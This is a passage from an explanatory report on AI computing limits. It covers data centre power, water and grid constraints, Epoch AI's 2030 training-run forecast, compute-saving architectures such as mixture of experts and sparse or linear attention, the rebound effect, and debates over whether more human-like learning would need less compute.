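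Data centres account for less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and AI for only part of that. Ostrovsky estimates that about 65% of data centres' electricity is nonrenewable, compared with 57% for the American grid, because many new sites burn gas. A gas plant emits about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the example run would emit around 39,000 tonnes if it used only gas power.

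Water use varies with the cooling system. Gillin reports that a large data centre can consume up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. That is a maximum, not an average, but it could matter a great deal in a dry area. Gillin also cites a September 2026 survey by the news site Heatmap in which three quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities. Activists have organised more than 130 protests. So far, developers are still proposing large sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for sites above 100 MW in the first half of the year.

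Forecasts of these effects are much less certain than the measurements. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, still only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Gillin quotes a United Nations estimate that AI will consume as much water in 2027 as Denmark does in a year. Data centres are also one of the main causes of growth in total American electricity use, which barely rose for two decades. A government forecast cited by the World Economic Forum shows it rising from 4,195 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 4,391 in 2027.

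Anthropic argues that the United States has the money and skill to meet the demand, and that the problem is an energy system unused to growth. Google and Microsoft have pledged to become carbon neutral by 2030, and they sign long-term contracts for clean power. Google recently signed a deal for 155 MW of solar power in Oklahoma, according to Data Center World's *Data center digest*, but New Carlisle's computers alone can draw nearly seven times as much, day and night. These contracts also don't help people who live beside a gas turbine or whose utility has to build new lines. The IEA favours charging data centres for the grid upgrades they cause and connecting them sooner if they agree to cut their demand at busy times.

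### The forecast to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers kept quadrupling training compute every year. It estimated the maximum size that each physical limit would allow.

| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
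| Chips | 20–400 million H100s or equivalent | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Bandwidth between sites | 4–20 petabits a second | 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 |
| Delays between chips | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Such a run would use 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B but only about 200 times its 27 MW of power, or roughly 6 GW. This estimate assumes that chips become four times as efficient, that switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles efficiency again, and that runs last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later forecast 4 to 16 GW.

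The fourfold trend would have put the largest training run at about 8 × 10^26 FLOP by mid-2026, but the largest publicly known run is still Grok 4's, which used 5 × 10^26. A shortage of hardware can't explain the gap, because Colossus 2 could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. That is already above the low end of what Epoch AI expected from a single campus in 2030. Companies are using their chips for other things, and three companies use Colossus 2. Physical limits therefore matter more at present for total computing, including experiments and serving users, than for the size of any one run.

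### Grid connections and generation

Before a grid operator connects a large site or a power plant, it has to study how the connection would change power flows across the network. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the queue for these studies is the real obstacle, because the US has no general shortage of energy. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and now waits 55. Data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

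Equipment has become scarcer too. The 2024 study allowed up to two years for the delivery of an electrical transformer. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, now puts the wait at four to five years. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation.

The largest sites have slipped by much less. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 1 GW of total power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. Its later estimates suggest New Carlisle got there around March and Colossus 2 between April and June. The companies behind these sites can pay for ways around the queue, but smaller developers may not be able to.

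Developers can generate power on site. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. But AI servers can change their load by more than half within a second, and a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. The IEA calculates that developers must install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. Turbines are also scarce after orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects gas plants at data centres to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, but only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building.

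Data centres could also use less power at peak times. Grids are built for the busiest hours of the year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand. Operators have barely begun to try this, partly because interrupting a training run is technically difficult.

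Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Doubling its price would add only about 6% to the cost of the example run, so developers can outbid almost any other customer. This is the main reason Epoch AI now considers power less of a bottleneck than most people think. CSIS accepts that developers care little about the price but believes they still can't get power soon enough.

### Chips and memory

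The 2024 study projected that manufacturers would increase their output of AI chips by 30 to 100% a year, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last. Together, these rates imply that the computing power sold would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is within that range.

A shortage of memory may now limit growth. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips mounted beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The IEA says the shortage developed over about six months and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. In 2024, Epoch AI named this memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor as the two main constraints. Both need specialised factories, which take years to build.

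Training compute also can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Each year it has grown fivefold, while the supply of computing power has grown 2.5-fold and runs have become 1.4 times longer. The remaining growth, about 1.4-fold a year, must come from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI assumed that one run could use at most about a quarter of all AI capacity.

### How long a run can last

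A developer can do more computation with the same chips by training for longer, but a long run ties it to old methods and old hardware. Suppose that the useful computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, and that the model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years earlier, with the methods and chips of that time, so what it achieves is proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

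which is greatest when L = 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's estimate. If methods improve sixfold a year, as the Rosetta Stone study found, it falls to 5.7 months.

If training runs kept lengthening at their past rate, they would reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. The limit would arrive sooner if methods improved faster.

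### Moving data between chips and sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can train one model across several. The chips at each site process part of a batch of text, and the sites then combine the results to adjust the model before the next batch begins.

Epoch AI gives the example of a model with 16 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each. Each exchange of adjustments between sites sends the whole set twice, which takes 5 seconds through a single modern switch carrying 51.2 terabits a second. The signal's travel time adds only 0.11 seconds, even around an 11,000 km loop of fibre. In 300 days the sites could make 5.2 million adjustments. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the run would cover about 3.1 × 10^14 tokens and use 3 × 10^28 FLOP. More switches and fibre raise the limit to the range in the table, and they cost little compared with the chips.

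Delays inside a site are harder to remove. A model's layers have to run in order, and the chips that share a layer must exchange results before the next one starts. Each exchange takes only millionths of a second, but a larger model has more layers and needs more batches, so the delays add up. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), which Epoch AI published a few months after its forecast, was less optimistic. It found that moving data would begin to limit training beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP and make it impossible beyond 2 × 10^31, unless developers could use much larger batches. Epoch AI expected runs to reach these limits around 2027. The largest known run is still 40 times smaller than the first limit.

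Epoch AI has since described how a 10 GW training run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, and the planned sites in the table above fit that expectation.

### Which limit comes first

Memory and chip production now look most likely to be the first limits on the world's total AI computing, at least until the end of 2027. Developers who can't get a grid connection can move to another region, burn gas or promise to cut demand at peak times, but they have no comparable substitute for memory. The steady growth of the largest sites also suggests that limited access to power has delayed companies more than it has stopped them.

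The case is not strong, because turbines and transformers are also scarce, and long waits for them would rule out some of those alternatives. CSIS argues the opposite, that access to advanced chips is a secondary concern because the big cloud companies can't power all the chips they already own. The IEA sees shortages in both supply chains, and it warned in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 that data centres were pushing grids close to their limits, as 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reports.

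Later in the decade, time or money may limit growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each increase in scale takes longer to build than the last, and that investors will want to see the results of one before they pay for the next. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

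The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need the equivalent of about 21 million H100s for nine months. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. If the largest site kept growing at the pace from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, one site would be big enough in about April 2030, and the run would end around the start of 2031. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve the number of chips needed and bring both dates forward by almost a year. The forecast therefore remains physically plausible but leaves little room for delay.

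## How much compute do more efficient architectures save?

Model designs in use in 2026 save a lot of computation, which helps developers who are short of chips or power. In a controlled test, a mixture of experts matched a conventional model while using about a seventh of the training compute, and newer forms of attention have cut the computation for very long texts by almost three quarters. But developers have used much of the saving to build larger models and to process and generate more text, so total spending and energy use have kept rising.

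### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. In a conventional, or dense, model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts divides that network into many small ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

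Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, its router picks 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56. *Kimi K3*, a summary of the team's technical report, puts the total at 2.78 trillion parameters, with 104.2 billion active for each token. These figures are enough to work out where the parameters are. If R billion belong to the experts the router chooses from, and S billion work on every token, then

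R + S = 2,780

R/56 + S = 104.2

This gives about 2,724 billion parameters in the experts (R) and about 56 billion that are always active (S). Each token uses all of S but only about 49 billion of the expert parameters, so 96% of the model is unused for that token.

K3 therefore needs about 1/27 as much computation per token as a dense model with 2.78 trillion parameters. This ratio overstates the saving, because the dense model would predict text better. A fair comparison would use a dense model that reaches the same loss as K3.

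In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a mixture of experts with a dense model for the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. After training more than 300 models to find good settings, they built a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The models' final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the mixture of experts averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. By the 6ND rule, the mixture of experts used 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense model used 3.7 × 10^22, just over seven times as much. The dense model did better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 48.0 and the mixture of experts scored 35.7.

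The main drawback is memory use. The hardware has to hold every expert, because the next token may need any of them. At 4 bits per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 H100s before they stored any text. A dense model with only as many parameters as K3 uses for each token would fit on one. Kimi recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely connected chips, since tokens must keep moving to the chips that hold their experts. With memory chips in short supply, a design that saves arithmetic by using more memory is less advantageous than its FLOP count suggests. Tian and colleagues counted only FLOPs and acknowledge that real running times can differ.

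A mixture of experts also needs more text. In the Ling team's fits, the optimal number of training tokens at 10^22 FLOP is about 1.8 times that for a dense model. Developers also have to balance the load throughout training, because if the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle.

### Why long texts are expensive

To process a token, an attention layer computes a query, which represents the kind of information relevant to that token, and compares it with a key for every earlier token. It then mixes information from those tokens, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match best. The thousandth token therefore needs about a thousand comparisons. A text of n tokens needs roughly n²/2 in each layer, so a text 1,000 times as long needs a million times as many.

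The 6ND rule leaves out this computation. In a standard dense Transformer with layers as wide as K3's (7,168 numbers), it equals all the other computation when the context reaches about 86,000 tokens, or twelve times the width. Chatbot conversations are usually much shorter, but an agent working on a large software project can easily exceed that length.

Memory is a second problem. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the text. The chip has to read this cache again for every new token. Reading memory is often slower than the arithmetic, so a long text can leave expensive processors idle.

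### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, a component called an indexer uses little compute to select a small number of earlier tokens for each token. The full attention calculation then runs only on the selected tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen team describes a recent version in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The indexer groups the text into blocks of four tokens, scores each block and keeps up to 512 of them, or 2,048 tokens. Attention then covers only about 0.2% of the tokens in a million-token text. The attention part of the model ran 7.6 times as fast when processing a text of that length and 4.9 times as fast when generating text.

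The selection did little harm to performance. The average score across eight ordinary benchmarks rose slightly, from 75.9 to 76.8. On a test of finding several matching passages in a long text, the sparse version scored about a point lower at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens but almost ten points higher at 512,000 (40.5 versus 30.7).

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that combine selection with compression. Some layers merge the stored information for every few tokens into one entry and then select among the entries. These alternate with layers that compress the text much more heavily and attend to everything that remains. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. The saving is much smaller on short texts, where attention accounts for little of the compute.

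With sparse attention, compute still grows with the square of the text's length, because the indexer has to score the whole text for each new token. Qwen scores the text in blocks of four, which only divides that work by four. Sparse attention also saves little in pretraining, most of which uses short passages. Qwen switched it on only for a final stage of about 200 billion tokens. It saves compute mainly in inference and in RL, where the model writes long attempts.

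### Linear attention and state-space layers

A more radical option is to stop storing every token. A linear attention layer keeps a table of numbers of fixed size, called its state, and updates it as each token arrives. In the version Qwen uses, the update is

new state = α × old state + β × key × (new value − value already stored for that key).

The model computes α and β from the current token. α sets how much of the old state to keep, and β sets how strongly to write the new information. Because the layer writes only the difference from what it has already stored, repeated information doesn't accumulate. Each token takes the same amount of compute however long the text is, so total compute grows in proportion to length.

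State-space layers, such as the Mamba-2 layers in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, also carry a fixed-size state. Both resemble the older LSTMs in that respect, but the mathematical form of their updates lets a chip process many tokens in parallel during training.

A fixed-size state can't hold everything in a growing text. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which presents two models built mainly from linear attention, notes that linear layers do about as well as standard attention on most tasks but are worse at retrieving particular details. Developers therefore mix the two. Qwen3.8 and K3 use three linear layers for every layer with full or sparse attention, and the larger model in *Every Attention Matters* uses seven. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that combines Mamba layers, attention layers and a mixture of experts. If a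 quarter of the layers use full attention, the compute needed to process a very long text falls to about a quarter but still grows with the square of the text's length.

The evidence on whether hybrids also perform better is mixed. Qwen trained versions of a model with 3 billion active parameters on the same 480 billion tokens. The hybrid with linear attention averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, and the version with full attention averaged 49.9. But *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that, at 0.48 billion parameters, several hybrids had nearly the same loss curves as a model with full attention. Differences in handling long texts were larger but shrank with more training. Perhaps the hybrids' advantage appears only in bigger models, or only on benchmarks. Qwen found elsewhere that a change that lowered the loss by only 0.002 raised the average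 benchmark score by 2 points.

### Cheaper arithmetic and better optimisers

Low precision reduces the computing resources each operation needs, but not the number of operations. A number stored in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory of one stored in 16, and suitable chips can multiply 4-bit numbers much faster. The main danger is rounding error, but *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports pretraining on up to 25 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format with losses that closely followed those of 16-bit training. Nvidia had to keep some sensitive layers at higher precision because up to 40% of the values in one type of layer rounded to zero.

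The gain also depends on the hardware. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in 4 bits, which saves memory, but existing chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could be a third more efficient at multiplying 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones.

Optimisers save compute by making each training step more useful. DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8 and K3 all use Muon, which adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't account for almost all of it. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts Muon's gain at about twofold, similar to the gain of the older AdamW over plain gradient descent. The figure is rough and the source is weak, but DeepSeek also reports faster learning and more stable training.

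### A lower curve or a steeper one?

For larger models, the savings depend mostly on whether a design shifts the scaling curve or makes it steeper. In the Chinchilla formula, lowering the coefficients A or B shifts the curve, and raising the exponents α or β makes it steeper. With the corrected constants, for example, lowering B by 10% would let a developer reach the same loss with about 25% less data at any model size.

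Hybrids seem mostly to shift the scaling curve. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted scaling laws to Transformers, purely linear models and hybrids that differed only in architecture. It describes the expected benefit of hybrids as a reduction in the data needed by a fixed factor.

The compute saved by mixture of experts seems to grow with scale. With the constants that Tian and colleagues published, the saving grows by about 26% with each tenfold rise in compute, for a model that uses about 3% of its experts. The formula gives a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and would give about an 18-fold saving at 10^26. An influential 2022 study found instead that the advantage fades in large models. Tian and colleagues think it found this because its researchers trained every model on the same amount of text, which left the mixtures of experts undertrained.

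The explanation is plausible, and the test with 17.5 billion parameters supports the formula at about 17 times the compute of the largest runs it was based on. But a single test is better evidence for the size of the saving than for its growth with compute. The 18-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, since 10^26 FLOP is about 2,700 times the compute used by even the dense model in that test.

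Other designs may also steepen the curve. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports larger exponents for models that grow during training, for instance by passing the text through the same layers more times as training goes on. One such model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks using about a twentieth of the compute. Some of that gain presumably comes from better data and other improvements since 2020. If that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, the new model took about 10^21 FLOP, far less than frontier models use, so nobody yet knows whether the steeper curve continues to their scale.

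### Millidge's argument

Comparing architectures at fixed compute may miss much of what architecture research is for. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues that its main purpose is to remove the obstacles that stop developers from using more compute. Clean scaling laws appear only once nothing else limits the model. When one obstacle is removed, developers scale up until they meet the next.

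Residual connections are an early example of a more efficient architecture. They add each layer's output to a running total instead of passing it through every later layer, which made it possible to train models with many layers. Millidge estimates that mixture of experts let developers increase total parameters about a hundredfold beyond what dense models had allowed. Newer designs such as DeepSeek-V4 widen the running total, because all the information passing between layers has to fit in it.

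Millidge's best example is normalising the queries and keys in attention, which barely changes the loss of a small model but stops the attention scores in a large one from growing so large that training breaks down. An ablation like those of Gundlach and colleagues, on a model with 3.6 million parameters, would probably have found almost no benefit from it. Patel and Han cite Millidge in arguing that their own experiment undervalued better recipes.

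The argument is hard to test directly, because nobody will spend a frontier budget on a run they expect to fail. Qwen's stress tests come closest. The team trained models at four times the best learning rate to imitate the instability of larger runs. The previous design's loss spiked often, while the new design's loss stayed stable.

Mixture of experts fits the argument less well, because it cut compute sevenfold in models far too small for any such obstacle to have arisen. Millidge allows for this, since he suspects that most bottlenecks are inefficiencies that already exist at small scale and get worse as models grow. That would also explain why some designs steepen the scaling curve.

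### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which can cancel part or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when British coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient.

Whether total spending falls depends on how strongly use responds to price. If use grows in proportion to price^(−ε), then

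total spending ∝ price^(1−ε).

If the price of a token falls to a tenth and the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, use rises about threefold and spending falls by two thirds. If ε is 1.5, use rises about 32-fold and spending triples.

Efficiency gains have not so far reduced AI's total electricity use or capital spending. According to the IEA, energy per task is falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to the same kinds of task, the number of tasks would have had to grow about 15-fold. Cloud companies' capital spending has also kept rising steeply.

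Part of the explanation is that each task now uses many more tokens. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, so a 500-token chatbot answer costs less than a cent. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K3 cost $2.03 per task, about 270 times as much as the chatbot answer, though half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for about the same accuracy. K3 can also handle a million tokens at once, up from K2's 128,000, and filling the longer limit takes about 60 times as many comparisons in each layer of full attention. DeepSeek presents V4's savings as a way to make longer reasoning and longer tasks practical.

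These totals don't show how much of the growth cheaper tokens caused. Models also became more useful, and demand might have grown quickly at constant prices. But while customers want more computing than the cloud companies can supply, as Microsoft said they did in autumn 2026, a more efficient model is unlikely to save electricity, because the same chips keep running and produce more tokens. That would change if demand levelled off. OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn could be an early sign of this, although two months is a short time.

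### What developers did with the savings

Comparing successive models from the same company shows whether better designs have replaced scaling or extended it. The figures for DeepSeek's training compute are estimates from the 6ND rule, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (here, only the active ones) and the number of training tokens.

| Change of model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
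|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro | 671 billion to 1.6 trillion | 37 to 49 billion | 2.9× |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Flash | 671 to 284 billion | 37 to 13 billion | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 1.04 to 2.78 trillion | 33 to 104 billion | 3.2×, if trained on as much text |
| Qwen's 397B model to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 397 to 125 billion | 17 to 6 billion | 0.11× |

Developers of the largest models have used efficiency gains to scale further. Moonshot estimates that changes to architecture, training methods and data together made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. It could have matched K2 with 40% of the compute, but instead built a model that uses 3.2 times as much compute per token. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, K3's effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency gain) would be about eight times K2's. Extra raw compute would account for 56% of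 that increase on a logarithmic scale.

Smaller models can replace older ones with less training compute. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used about a ninth of its predecessor's training FLOPs, yet beat it on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the rest. It also has 51 billion parameters in lookup tables, which are stored in ordinary memory and need almost no computation. V4-Flash used less compute than V3 but did better than V3.2 on most benchmarks before post-training. However, these models only had to match or narrowly beat an earlier one, and some small models still depend on large ones. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia trained its newest pair by distilling each from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model for a trillion tokens.

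Anthropic is the main exception among frontier AI companies. It seems to have used better methods instead of larger training runs, though it hasn't published how much of this came from architecture, and its total spending on compute kept growing.

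## Could a different kind of system need far less?

The designs in the previous section save compute, but they all still learn by predicting enormous amounts of text. Some prominent researchers consider this a wasteful route to intelligence and think a system that learned more as people do would need far less data and power. People are good evidence that such learning is possible. But so far, the systems that have learned from very little either solve only narrow puzzles or make up for having less text by using more compute. A better learner would probably also improve with scale, so finding one might not reduce the demand for compute.

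### How little people need

A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the age of 15, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. The brain's computing rate is much less certain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match it, within a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. The table compares these figures over 15 years with the example run of 10^26 FLOP, assuming the run uses text in the Chinchilla ratio.

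| | Person, 15 years | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 14 trillion | 140,000 |
| Energy | 2.6 MWh | 97 GWh | 37,000 |
| Computation | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 200 |

On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain does slightly less computation while growing up than it took to train Chinchilla. If so, about half of the energy gap, on a logarithmic scale, exists because the brain uses less energy per operation, an advantage that no learning method could reproduce on today's chips. The gap also mostly disappears after training. At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours, a chatbot's short answer takes as much energy as a brain uses in just under two minutes.

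The gap in words is the critics' best evidence. One reply is that evolution had already done most of the training. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), discussed this with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). He accepts that evolution helped people greatly with vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. The size of the genome is consistent with this view, since it holds less than a gigabyte, enough to specify a learning method but not much knowledge. Sutskever also applies his argument to language, but it is weaker there because people may have been speaking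 for long enough to evolve for it.

Another reply is that children learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has often made the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

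At 4 bytes per token, the example run's 18 trillion tokens come to about 7 × 10^13 bytes, so by this count the child has had more data than the model. Much of the child's data is repetitive, though. People born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't explain how children learn language from so few words.

Models also learn far more than any one person knows, but that can't be the whole reason they need more text. Sutskever argues that a 15-year-old knows much less but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that AI systems make. A teenager who has experienced a hundred million words of a language speaks it fluently. If the corrected Chinchilla formula holds for so little text, a model of any size that reads that many words once will have a loss of at least 4.1 nats. This is equivalent to choosing among 60 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla.

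### Hooker, Sutskever and LeCun

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's blog post about the essay, lists some of her examples. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's own lab, beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

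These comparisons exaggerate the reduction in compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24, so a 22-fold difference in size becomes a fivefold difference in compute. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still fast, but it is typical of developers catching up with an existing model, and Falcon was not at the frontier. Hooker's examples are good evidence against judging a model by its size. They also support the doubts about legal limits based on training compute that Hooker (2024) raised earlier in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. They do not show whether the strongest models could stop growing.

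Sutskever is more concerned with what scaling has done to research. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies followed one recipe because buying more compute and data was a low-risk investment. But the data are finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and says that a student who also does very well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He thinks RL can make the problem worse when companies design training tasks to resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on.

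Sutskever expects RL to improve through wider use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. He thinks value functions would only speed up learning that is possible without them. He has ideas about the deeper problem but says he can't discuss them, so outsiders can't test them.

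Sutskever argues that finding a new method doesn't require the most compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only because it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever agreed, and he also accepts that much more compute helps a company build the best system. He later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

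LeCun objects to training models to predict words, because such models learn about the world only through people's descriptions of it. He would train a system on video and other sensory data instead. The system would predict a compact summary of what comes next rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. The result would be a world model, which the system could use to predict the effects of an action before taking it.

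V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, learned in this way from more than a million hours of video. After training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of those recordings. The robot training therefore needed very little data, but only after large-scale pretraining. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. A world model could replace language models only if it also matched them at work such as programming, which V-JEPA 2 was not built to do.

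### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers tend to work as if their computers will stay the same, so they build human knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but within a few years far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat those built around human strategy.

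The essay supports any general method that improves with computation, including methods nobody has invented yet, although people often cite it in favour of making language models bigger. LeCun's world models could be one such method, since they learn from raw video without hand-written rules about objects. The essay does argue against the hope that clever design will make large amounts of computation unnecessary.

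Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right method. In a September 2025 interview, also with Patel, he said they imitate what people have written, have no real goal and don't learn from what happens after they act. Because language models depend so heavily on human knowledge, he suspects that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

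Reinforcement learning partly answers this, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But developers choose the tasks, and the model's parameters usually stop changing when training ends. Sutton wants a system that keeps learning while people use it.

### Ceilings that language models have passed

Some specific predictions about what language models couldn't do have fared badly. LeCun argued that their errors would accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

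(1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct only about once in 22,000 attempts. But a model that reasons can notice a mistake and go back, so one wrong token needn't ruin the answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The 27-hour time horizons that METR measured in November 2026 also involve far more steps than the formula seems to allow.

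Much of the difficulty frontier models had with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, came from the software around the models. The best verified score by a frontier model was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when the history grew too long. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's parameters, though some games were rerun at a higher reasoning setting.

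A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a private set of games using standard software that lets a model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test cost $26,000, so Sutskever could still be right that people learn new things much more efficiently. But the low scores in the spring were not evidence of a limit on what language models can do.

### Very small models on ARC puzzles

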